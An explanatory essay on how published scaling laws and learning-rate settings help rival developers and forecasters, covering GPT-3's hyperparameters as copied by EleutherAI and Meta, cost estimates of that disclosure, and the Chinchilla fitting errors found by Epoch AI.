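# How much published scaling laws and learning-rate rules help rivals and forecasters

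## What a published scaling law contains and how to measure what it saves

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Developers fit these formulas to many small, cheap training runs and use them to plan a large, expensive one. Some developers publish their results, which competitors can then use without paying for the small runs themselves, and forecasters can extend the curves to predict AI progress. How much either group gains depends on what the developer published, which varies from one scaling law to another.

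The runs in question are pretraining runs. Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. By convention, N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It never reaches zero, because nobody can fully predict what people write next.

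At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The batch size is the amount of text per step, and the learning rate sets how far the parameters move. Developers choose both before training starts and call such settings hyperparameters. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, which trains and hosts open models, shows how a bad learning rate affects training. The company trained the same 1-billion-parameter model four times on 45 billion tokens, changing only the learning rate. At 0.05, the loss rose sharply almost at once and never recovered. At 0.0001, it fell steadily but slowly. The two middle values, 0.0005 and 0.005, gave similar results, although the second is ten times the first.

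Each parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations per training token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6·N·D operations, or FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only the active ones. One billion parameters and 20 billion tokens come to 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Doubling either number doubles the compute, so with a fixed amount of compute, a bigger model has to train on less text. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, that the approximation may fail for models that take in very long documents at once, though it made no visible difference in their own refits.

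### Four things that go by the same name

A loss formula uses a model's size (N) and amount of training data (D) to predict how good the model will be. The most widely used form, which DeepMind's Chinchilla paper popularized in 2022, is L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E is the loss that no amount of scale can remove, and the other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data.

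An allocation rule, such as N = k·C^a, specifies how to split a budget but not the resulting loss. Anyone who has a loss formula can derive an allocation rule from it, but not the reverse. Minimizing L with C = 6·N·D held fixed gives the best split where α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β, so N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Researchers still often fit the allocation rule directly because, as Li and colleagues point out, the extra unknowns in a loss formula add noise and make fitting harder.

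A fitted hyperparameter rule gives a good learning rate or batch size for a given scale. Researchers derive the rule by testing many settings at several small compute budgets and fitting a line to the best setting at each budget.

A transfer method uses theory to pursue the same goal. It rescales the model's starting values and step sizes so that the best learning rate stays the same at every size, which lets the developer tune a small model and keep the setting for a large one. The published result is a procedure that depends much less on someone else's data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), from Meta and New York University, judge that many methods of both kinds work reasonably well, probably because big models still train well when their settings are somewhat off.

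### Fitting a line and stretching it

Suppose a developer trains well-tuned models at four budgets and knows that the floor is 1.70. The numbers are invented.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Loss above the floor | Logarithm (base 10) of the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.30 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| 10^19 | 2.83 | 1.13 | 0.05 |
| 10^20 | 2.50 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| 10^21 | 2.27 | 0.57 | −0.24 |

The last column drops by about 0.15 per row, and a constant drop is what a power law produces. If the excess loss is k·C^(−a), its logarithm is log k − a·log C, which is a straight line with slope −a when plotted against log C. Ordinary linear regression gives a ≈ 0.15. Extending the line by three rows to 10^24 FLOP, a thousand times the largest run, gives an excess of about 0.20 and a predicted loss of 1.90.

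If the exponent is slightly wrong, 0.14 instead of 0.15, but the line still passes through the last point, the predicted excess is 2% too high one row further on. After three rows it is 7% too high, or about 0.014 in loss. On the true curve the developer would reach the forecast loss with 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so an error of 0.01 in the exponent misjudges the compute needed for that loss by more than a third. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which uncertainty in the exponent widens the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs.

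A single poorly tuned run can cause such errors. Lourie and colleagues give the exact sensitivities for evenly spaced scales. With four pilot runs and a target three steps beyond them, the forecast multiplies an error in the logarithm of the largest run's excess loss by 1.6, while the same error in the second-smallest run shrinks to a fifth of its size. If poor tuning had left the 10^21 run at a loss of 2.30 instead of 2.27, the predicted excess loss at 10^24 would rise by nearly 9%.

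And the developer in the example was lucky to know the floor. Floors of 1.60 and 1.80 fit the same four losses to within about 0.01. They give exponents of 0.135 and 0.168, and forecasts of 1.86 and 1.95. Lourie and colleagues saw this in real runs: fits to independent samples agreed closely near the data and then drifted apart, because the estimated floor varied wildly from sample to sample. (Li and colleagues add a complaint about the logarithm trick itself. It is very common, but it exaggerates errors at small values, and they advise against it.)

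Published error bars do not always reflect any of this. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered data points from a figure in the Chinchilla paper and recomputed the confidence interval for Chinchilla's allocation exponent. The central value stayed near 0.5, but the interval was about 0.045 wide, compared with about 0.001 in the original. Extrapolated over a thousandfold increase in compute, the model sizes implied by the two ends of the wider interval differ by 36%, while those implied by the narrower interval differ by less than 1%.

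### Which parts travel

A published fit bundles together several things that a reader can reuse to very different degrees.

The functional form is the easiest part of a published scaling law to reuse, because a rival can refit it to its own runs. The choice of form can also have a large effect on accuracy. *Skaling* (2026) compared several forms by fitting each to low-compute runs and predicting the results of 112 high-compute runs. Its preferred form had an average error of 0.60%, and the additive Chinchilla form's error on the same data was 3.9 times as large.

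Exponents measured on one model apply fairly well to similar models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers, the standard architecture of language models, with and without four refinements that came into use after 2017, and found nearly identical exponents. But these models had at most 29 million parameters, and Zhao and Ren caution that new data or a new training protocol can change the exponent as well as the floor.

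A scaling law's constants transfer worst to other training setups because they set the level of the curve, which depends on local details. For example, a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can raise the loss per token by cutting longer pieces, without making the model any worse. Learning-rate constants also transfer poorly. Hugging Face warns that published values suit someone else's data and architecture, and that the original team may have picked them early and never revisited them.

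A scaling law is fitted to a limited range of training runs, and the field has no consensus on how far beyond that range it stays accurate. Only 13 of the 51 papers in Li and colleagues' survey trained models beyond 2 billion parameters. The choice of range can also change the result. When Li and colleagues refitted existing runs using only those with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the estimated optimum at large budgets was below 18, but it was above 22 when they used only runs with at least 22.

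Conventions define what a scaling law's numbers mean: which parameters count, how the learning rate falls during training, and which tokenizer and validation text are used. The evidence on how much they matter is mixed. Li and colleagues found, on one set of runs, that leaving out the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into numbers) gave substantially different laws, which diverged further at large scale. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting and got a reasonable law from each. I think these results are compatible, because Lourie and colleagues predicted losses only up to 268 million parameters and used one convention throughout each fit. Conventions cause problems when readers don't know which ones were used. Fifteen of the surveyed papers do not describe how they counted parameters or FLOP, and only 19 came with analysis code.

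### Three ways to count the savings

People who ask how much a disclosure helped a rival tend to mix up three quantities.

Search cost avoided is the compute and staff effort of the experiments the rival no longer has to run. Calendar time saved is how much sooner the rival finishes. Experiments run side by side can use a lot of compute in a few days, so skipping them may save a lot of compute but little time.

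Compute-equivalent gain compares methods by the compute they need to reach the same result. Davidson and colleagues introduced it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) to measure improvements that developers add after training. Gundlach and colleagues define it for training methods as a function f(C) such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute. The gain depends on the choice of old method and can change with scale. For instance, a slightly wrong allocation exponent wastes almost no compute near the pilot runs, but wastes more with every tenfold step in scale away from them.

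A hypothetical case shows how widely the three can differ. A developer is planning a 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP and does not know the right learning rate. It could try eight values at each of 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, then fit a line through the best value at each scale and extend it to the main run. The 24 small runs would use 8.9 × 10^21 FLOP in total, which is 0.9% of the main run, or about a day on the same machines. If the developer instead guessed, and the finished model was only as good as a well-tuned run with half the compute, the guess would waste 5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than fifty times the compute used by the small runs.

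If a competitor then publishes the formula, the developer gets a compute-equivalent gain of 2 over the bad guess. Compared with running the sweep, the formula saves 0.9% of the compute and about a day. All of these figures are correct, and which one matters depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. A company with 10^24 FLOP available would almost certainly have run the sweep.

Real models often tolerate a wider range of learning rates than this example does. In 100-billion-token tests for its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, Hugging Face found that a learning rate of 0.0002 was clearly better than 0.0001, but 0.0003 was only slightly better than 0.0002. Batch sizes between 2 and 4 million tokens made little difference. Lourie and colleagues tried random settings and measured the share that came close to the best achievable loss. That share rose from 7.9% for models of 4 million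 parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Since good settings become easier to find as models grow, a large developer can find them without much help.

Fitting a loss formula takes more searching, at least if one starts from tiny models. Lourie and colleagues saw no law with 4 configurations per model size and could not estimate one reliably with 16. The law became visible at 64 and accurate at 256. This search still takes little compute by industrial standards. They estimate that one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. By that estimate, running 256 configurations at each of their four smallest sizes takes about a third of the compute of a single billion-parameter run. But as the invented table showed, fits this small do not extrapolate far, so a company planning a frontier model needs larger pilots, which take more compute.

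A published rule can save a developer at most what it would otherwise spend on experiments. SmolLM3 took 437,760 GPU-hours in all, of which 69,120, or 16%, went on pretraining ablations (test runs that change one component at a time). Learning rate and batch size accounted for only part of those. The room for savings looks much greater at large companies. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimated that final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. They argue that a rival who learns what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost.

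That is true, but the remainder also covers synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models, and a scaling formula replaces none of these. If followers skip the search, they should devote a larger share to final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't clearly fit it, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

### What forecasters need

Forecasters don't train models, so they have no use for a learning rate that works on one company's machines. It helps them to know how fast loss falls with compute, over what range someone has checked that trend, and how wide the error bars are. Raw data points and predictions made before a large run help most. The data points let forecasters refit the curve with a different minimum loss. Constants that a rival can't use can still help forecasters track one developer's progress against its own earlier level.

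Most forecasters care about capabilities, and loss is only an indirect measure of them. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier work in which models with equal loss had equal capabilities, provided the training data stayed the same, but developers change their data. Other work they cite found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) classes scaling laws as one of six kinds of innovation, alongside architecture, data and changes to the training process. Nine disclosures between 2020 and 2026 can help settle whether scaling laws are among the most useful of the six to a rival. The test in each case is whether anyone who had the formula skipped experiments they would otherwise have run, and whether those experiments would have cost much compared with what a disclosed architecture or dataset would have saved. The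 arithmetic so far suggests that formulas save a well-funded rival little. Forecasters may gain more, since most of them could not afford to run the experiments.

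## GPT-3's published settings and the groups that copied them

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The company sold access to the model and kept its weights private. But its paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), listed the number of layers, the width, the batch size and the peak learning rate for eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. OpenAI trained each of them on 300 billion tokens.

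The list gives settings at eight model sizes, which a reader can interpolate, but no formula. OpenAI gave some reasoning for the batch sizes. During training it measured the gradient noise scale, roughly how much the suggested direction of improvement varies from one batch to the next, and used larger batches where the variation was large. For the learning rate, the paper's account of training gives only the general finding that larger models need smaller learning rates. Readers therefore did not learn how hard OpenAI had searched for the settings.

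### Two replications

EleutherAI, a collective of mostly part-time researchers, wanted a large model that anyone could download. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, call a hyperparameter sweep for their 20-billion-parameter model intractable and explain that they used GPT-3's values as a guide. OpenAI had not trained a model of that size, so they interpolated between the learning rates of its 13-billion and 175-billion models. They took the batch size, about 3.15 million tokens, straight from the largest one. (The paper prints the interpolated rate as 0.97E-5. This must be a misprint for 0.97E-4, because OpenAI's two values are 1.0E-4 and 0.6E-4.)

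Judging by the numbers in the paper, EleutherAI ruled out a full-size sweep because it would have taken too long. GPT-NeoX-20B trained for 150,000 steps, or about 470 billion tokens, which took 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. At the speed EleutherAI reached on its 96 GPUs, a run of that size takes about eight weeks without interruptions, so trying four learning rates at full length would have taken more than seven months.

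A small learning-rate sweep, with eight runs of a 130-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter, would have taken the same machines less than an hour if they ran at the same speed. EleutherAI did use smaller experiments to choose its weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. But the best learning rate for a small model is too high for a big one, and finding out how fast it falls as models grow takes sweeps at several sizes. GPT-3's list showed that trend without the need for those sweeps.

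Meta had far more hardware and aimed to match GPT-3's sizes and performance more closely. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) "largely" followed GPT-3's hyperparameters to reduce the risk of unstable training. They changed some batch sizes, mostly to use their machines more efficiently.

| Parameters | GPT-3 learning rate | OPT learning rate | GPT-3 batch (tokens) | OPT batch (tokens) |
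|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| 1.3 billion | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 6.7 billion | 0.00012 | 0.00012 | 2 million | 2 million |
| 13 billion | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 2 million | 4 million |
| 175 billion | 0.00006 | 0.00012 | 3.2 million | 2 million |

The largest model, OPT-175B, is the exception. Meta set its learning rate at twice GPT-3's, and its loss diverged during training. The team recovered by lowering the rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. It is unclear whether using GPT-3's rate from the start would have prevented the divergence, because runs of this size diverge for other reasons too, and nobody trained a second OPT-175B at the lower rate.

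BigScience, the collaboration behind the open model BLOOM, also used GPT-3's hyperparameters in its pilot experiments. It set the learning rate to 0.0002, the value OpenAI had listed for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

### What the disclosure saved, by one estimate

In a 2022 study for the research organization Rethink Priorities of how GPT-3-like models spread between developers, Ben Cottier estimated that finding good hyperparameters takes 16% of the total compute cost of producing such a model, with a 90% interval of 3% to 40%. He estimated that OpenAI's decision to publish its values saved a replicator 8% of that cost (1% to 20%), or about $440,000 ($68,000 to $1.6 million).

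The 16% has two ingredients. One is the opinion of a researcher who had trained large language models at an industry lab, and who told Cottier that developers mostly run many experiments on smaller models and look for a pattern. This person put the cost at "maybe 10%? Definitely more than 1%, definitely less than 30%." The other is Cottier's own intuition, which was 35%, with an interval of 10% to 80%. He gave the expert three times the weight of his own view and averaged the central values and each bound separately:

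- central value: (3 × 10 + 35) / 4 = 16.25%
- lower bound: (3 × 1 + 10) / 4 = 3.25%
- upper bound: (3 × 30 + 80) / 4 = 42.5%

Cottier then rounded the figure and considered what a replicator would have done if OpenAI had not published its settings. The replicator could have started from settings that other developers had published for similar models. Those would probably have been further from the best values, so it would still have had to do some expensive testing. Cottier allowed for this by halving the figure, though he had no measurement to support that fraction.

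He converted the saving to dollars by applying it to his earlier estimate that OPT-175B cost $6 million in compute ($4 million to $10 million). Multiplying the central values gives $480,000, but his figure is $440,000 because it comes from a simulation that combines the whole ranges.

This is an honest guess, with its workings shown, and it can bear about as much weight as one remark from one anonymous expert. Without Cottier's intuition the central estimate falls to 10% and the saving to 5%, or $300,000. The definition is also broad. Cottier counts features of the architecture, such as the number of layers, as hyperparameters, so the 16% covers much more than learning rate and batch size. The invented learning-rate sweep in the previous section took only 0.9% of its main run. (That SmolLM3's ablations also came to 16% is a coincidence.)

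The percentage also depends on what counts as the total. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* notes that experiments can sometimes use ten times the resources of the final run. For a developer like that, 16% of the total would be nearly two full training runs, and it is hard to believe that choosing hyperparameters takes that much. The figure is more plausible for a replicator, which uses far fewer resources for research.

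OPT allows a loose check. Zhang and colleagues estimate that ablations, baselines and downtime roughly doubled the carbon emissions of the 175-billion-parameter model, and emissions should roughly track compute. The smaller OPT models have 120 billion parameters between them, so training them on the same amount of text would take about 0.7 times the compute of the 175-billion-parameter one. That leaves 0.3 of a final run, or 15% of the total, for all the ablations and downtime. But Meta already had GPT-3's settings, so this is the compute a replicator used after copying, and we can only guess how much it would have used otherwise.

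### Weeks saved, and what code and data were worth

Cottier also estimated that GPT-3's hyperparameters shortened the GPT-NeoX-20B project by two weeks, with an interval from zero to six weeks. Eight percent of an eight-week run is less than five days, so most of those two weeks would have to be staff time or time spent waiting for test runs.

His estimates for things OpenAI did not publish are larger.

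| Disclosure | Effect on GPT-NeoX-20B | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters (published) | two weeks saved | zero to six weeks |
| Training code (withheld) | two months lost | one to six months |
| Large datasets and the code to process them (withheld) | four weeks lost | one to ten weeks |

The estimate for code is based on the project's public repository, which EleutherAI started in December 2020 and worked on regularly until it released the model in February 2022. Cottier reasoned that having OpenAI's code would have saved EleutherAI much of this work, but not all of it, because every developer has to adapt its training code to its own hardware. He estimated that not having the code delayed Meta by only two weeks (one to six weeks), since Meta had more engineers and they were more experienced.

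The data estimate has less evidence behind it. Cottier knew that removing duplicates from the Pile, EleutherAI's 825-gigabyte text collection, had taken several days, and he assumed that the whole job took at least ten times as long. The Pile's public release saved others that work. Meta included a subset of it in OPT's training data, which Cottier thought may have shortened OPT's development by more than a week.

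These are again one person's guesses, and their intervals overlap, but they suggest that either OpenAI's code or its data would have helped EleutherAI, the developer that needed help most, more than the hyperparameters did. Cottier nevertheless concluded that implementation details had done more than code or data to spread GPT-3-like models, because developers nearly always published the details and usually withheld the rest. Of the nine models he studied, five came without training code and only GPT-NeoX-20B came with its full dataset.

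Architecture is harder to place in the table, but GPT-NeoX-20B allows one comparison. Black and colleagues adopted a published change that computes two parts of each layer in parallel instead of one after the other. In an earlier open codebase, this change had raised training speed by 15%, with similar loss early in training. A 15% gain in speed cuts machine time by 13%, so this single change saved more than the 8% that Cottier credits to all of GPT-3's hyperparameters.

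### The copied learning rate was often too low

There is strong evidence that GPT-3's published learning rate was too low, at least for small models, whereas Cottier's accounting assumes that the published settings were good. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained a 130-million-parameter model with AdamW, the standard algorithm for updating a model's parameters. They compared the GPT-3 recipe's learning rate of 0.0006 with a rate of 0.008, which is 13 times higher. In a run of about 10,000 steps, the higher rate reached the same loss on English web text in about half as many steps, a compute-equivalent gain of up to 2.

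The Stanford team was comparing AdamW with other optimizers. Several papers had reported new optimizers that were twice as fast as AdamW, but many had run AdamW at the learning rate inherited from GPT-3. After Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best was only about 1.1 times as fast. The copied learning rate had wasted compute in the baseline runs and made a series of research results look much better than they were.

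OpenAI did not necessarily choose its learning rate badly. It trained its 125-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, or 2,400 per parameter, over about 600,000 steps, and the groups that copied the rate used it in far shorter runs. Run length may not be the whole explanation, however, because the rule that Wen and colleagues fitted to their sweeps still gives a rate of 0.008 for their smallest model with sixteen times as much data.

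Wen and colleagues point to two other causes. The Sophia paper, which introduced one of the new optimizers, did tune AdamW's learning rate and found a low one best. But its experiments used the Pile, which is of lower quality than current datasets, and software that did not fully shuffle the text. When Wen and colleagues reproduced the work, they found that complete shuffling was crucial for training at a high rate. A learning rate of 0.0006 may be about right in such a setup, but it is wasteful with better data and software.

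Other groups' sweeps fit this reading. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports a tuned rate of 0.0006 for a 124-million-parameter model on two datasets, the same rate GPT-3 used. *TEON* (2026) tested rates from 0.0001 to 0.006 on a model of the same size and found 0.004 best. For a 774-million-parameter model, with a different schedule for lowering the rate during training, it found 0.0001 best, which is below the rate OpenAI used for its 760-million-parameter model. So tuned learning rates for models of about 125 million parameters range from 0.0006 to 0.008, depending on the data, the software and details of the architecture.

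GPT-3's batch sizes have held up better. OpenAI used half a million tokens per batch for its 125-million-parameter model. Wen and colleagues got the lowest loss for their 130-million-parameter model with about the same batch size, the smallest they list. OpenAI used one million tokens at 1.3 billion parameters. At 1.2 billion, Wen and colleagues found that half a million and one million were practically tied and that larger batches did worse. Batch size was also the setting for which OpenAI had described a measurement.

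A twofold waste would far exceed anything a replicator saves by skipping a search, but that result comes from a model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-NeoX-20B. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best of the three learning rates Wen and colleagues list is 0.002, ten times OpenAI's value at a similar size. It is also the lowest of the three, so their sweep does not show how much a run at 0.0002 would have lost.

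Doubling the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.004 raised the loss by 0.011, and doubling it again to 0.008 ruined the run. Doubling the training data lowered the loss by about 0.07, so making up for a learning rate twice as high as it should be takes about 10% more training. That is slightly more than the 8% Cottier thought a replicator saved.

Copying a cautious value made sense for EleutherAI partly because a rate that is too low wastes some compute, while one that is too high can ruin a run that the developer has the budget to do only once. Lourie and colleagues' finding that larger models tolerate a wider range of settings also suggests that the waste at 20 billion parameters was well below twofold. EleutherAI probably gave up some efficiency in exchange for a safe run and two weeks saved. Meta had enough hardware to restart when its higher rate failed, and a developer with that much hardware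 could also have run the sweep.

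## The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data

Rivals copied GPT-3's learning rate and the length of its training, 300 billion tokens. AI21 Labs trained the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 on the same amount of text, and DeepMind did the same with the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Microsoft and Nvidia trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 270 billion tokens. A published formula supported all of these choices, because it put most of any extra compute into a bigger model.

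### Two rules for the same budget

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) introduced the formula four months before GPT-3. The OpenAI team trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.4 times as big and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Larger models learn more from each token, and the team concluded that the most efficient use of compute is to train a very large model and stop long before it has finished improving.

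In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues reported a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. DeepMind had trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The exponents for model size and data both came out close to 0.5, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 3.2 times as big, trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

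The two rules differ little at small budgets and enormously at large ones. DeepMind tested its own by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues' constants turn that budget into a model of about 490 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. (Their formula takes the compute a run would need at a very small batch size, about half of what it really uses at the batch size they recommend. Halving the budget in this way also reproduces the model size that Hoffmann and colleagues derived from the OpenAI rule at 10^21 FLOP.)

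DeepMind made two direct comparisons. At 10^21 FLOP, it trained one model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the optimum under its own rule, and another with 4.74 billion, close to the optimum under OpenAI's rule. The smaller model ended with the lower loss. Chinchilla then scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, which had used about the same compute. The first comparison better isolates the effect of dividing compute differently, because for Chinchilla DeepMind had also switched to the AdamW optimizer and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and both changes helped in its smaller experiments.

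### Three ways to find the best split

DeepMind estimated the rule in three ways. In the first, it trained each model size for four different lengths of time and recorded the loss during training. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, it found the model with the lowest loss, then fitted a line through those models. This gave exponents of 0.50 for both model size and data.

The second method fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and varied the model size within each. A model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too big is trained on too little text, so the loss at each budget is lowest at some size in between. DeepMind fitted a parabola to find that size for each budget, then fitted a line through the results. The exponents were 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for data. Repeating the method on two other datasets gave size exponents of 0.50 for general web text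 and 0.53 for computer code.

The third method fitted the loss formula from the first section, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the final losses and worked out the best split algebraically. It takes a few lines. Since C = 6·N·D, a developer who has chosen N has also chosen D = C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger N lowers the second term and raises the third. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero, which means α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. Substituting for D once more and collecting the powers of N gives:

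N^(α+β) = (α·A / β·B) · (C/6)^β

Taking the root, and writing G for (α·A / β·B)^(1/(α+β)), the best split is:

- N = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))
- D = (1/G) · (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

The minimum loss E has dropped out, so an error in it leaves the split untouched.

The third method gave exponents of 0.46 and 0.54, similar to those from the other two. But the methods' estimates of the best model size differed substantially at Gopher's budget, from 40 billion parameters with the third method to 67 billion with the first. DeepMind chose 70 billion, citing practical considerations of data and computation.

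### One budget, three sets of constants

For their third method, Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These values give G = 1.34 and an exponent of 0.4516 on C/6. At Chinchilla's budget, C/6 is 9.8 × 10^22, so N is 1.34 × (9.8 × 10^22)^0.4516, or about 32 billion parameters. Dividing C/6 by N gives 3.0 trillion tokens.

That is a strange result for a paper that introduced a model more than twice that size. It also differs from the 40 billion that the paper derives from the same fit. Part of the explanation is that the published values were rounded. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found more digits in comments in the DeepMind paper's source files: E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. The group, from Epoch AI, also refitted the formula to data it recovered from one of DeepMind's figures.

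| Constants | α | β | A | B | Best N | Best D | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' refit | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |
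| Chinchilla as trained | | | | | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Rounding alone makes the formula's best model a fifth smaller and its training data a quarter larger. The error comes from β, the exponent on the number of training tokens. Rounding changes β by only 0.0049, but with a token count as large as 10^11, that increases the data term by 13%. The formula then overstates how much a shortage of text hurts the model, so the calculated optimum shifts toward a smaller model trained on more text.

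(The paper has a plain misprint too. Its table of projections from the third method lists 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP for a model of 175 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens. Multiplying out gives 1.26 × 10^25.)

### How Epoch AI found the error

Rounding does not explain the larger jump, from 41 billion to 73 billion. To explain it, Besiroglu and colleagues needed DeepMind's data. DeepMind had not published the data, but it had published a scatter plot whose file stored each dot's exact coordinates and color. The horizontal position gave the compute, the vertical position gave the model size, and the color gave the loss. The color scale had 256 shades, so they could read the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the 400-odd runs and excluded five that had extremely little text per parameter and oddly high losses. Including these five did not change their conclusions.

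When they fitted the same formula to the remaining 240 runs, they got different constants and a much better fit. One of DeepMind's lead authors then explained that the original fitting program had stopped before reaching the best constants. Such a program adjusts the constants step by step to reduce the total error, and stops once the improvements become negligible. DeepMind's program averaged the error over its 400 runs instead of adding it up, which made each improvement look 400 times smaller.

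The same mistake produced the overly narrow error bars mentioned in the first section. DeepMind had estimated its uncertainty by refitting the formula to 100 random subsets of the runs, a technique called bootstrapping. Each refit also stopped early, close to where it had started, so the estimates barely varied between subsets, even if the best-fitting constants did. The paper reports a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the size exponent, but its own unrounded constants give 0.4565, which is outside that range.

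Besiroglu and colleagues' interval was about 50 times as wide as DeepMind's. An error bar shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so matching DeepMind's would take about 600,000 runs, 2,500 times the 240 they had. Because their interval was wider, they found the data compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for budgets of 10^26 FLOP and above.

Rounding the printed constants caused most of the formula's poor fit, while early stopping caused most of the error in the recommended split between model size and data. Restoring the missing digits closes nearly nine-tenths of the gap in log-likelihood (a measure of how well the formula matches the data) between the printed constants and the refit.

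Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling*, a blog post, repeated the extraction from the original file and reported that Epoch AI had misread the model sizes by about 10%. Refitting the formula with the corrected sizes makes the best model about a tenth larger. But the correction assumes that a dashed line on the plot marks exactly 40 billion parameters, and the post later puts that line at 39.554 billion. With that value, Epoch AI's axis positions are correct.

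### Where OpenAI's exponent came from

Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the disagreement with OpenAI on the learning rate, an explanation that was widely accepted but mostly wrong. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during a run, and OpenAI had used one long schedule for every run. A model evaluated a tenth of the way through that schedule still has a high learning rate, so its loss is worse than it could have been, and short training looks less effective than it is.

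In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce OpenAI's result and then remove its causes one by one. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2, in more than 900 runs. They compared their results with OpenAI's raw exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered to 0.73 by correcting for batch size after the fact.

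| Setup | Size exponent, RefinedWeb | Size exponent, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to OpenAI's | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Also fitting the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tuned optimizer, constant learning rate | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI left this layer out of its compute figures. The omission hardly matters in a big model, but in the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained, the last layer holds 94% of the parameters they counted.

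Warmup is the opening phase of a training run, when the learning rate climbs from zero. OpenAI's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. The ideal run for a small model would have ended before the warmup did, so small models needed extra text to get through it. Larger models did not, so the best amount of text seemed to grow very slowly with scale.

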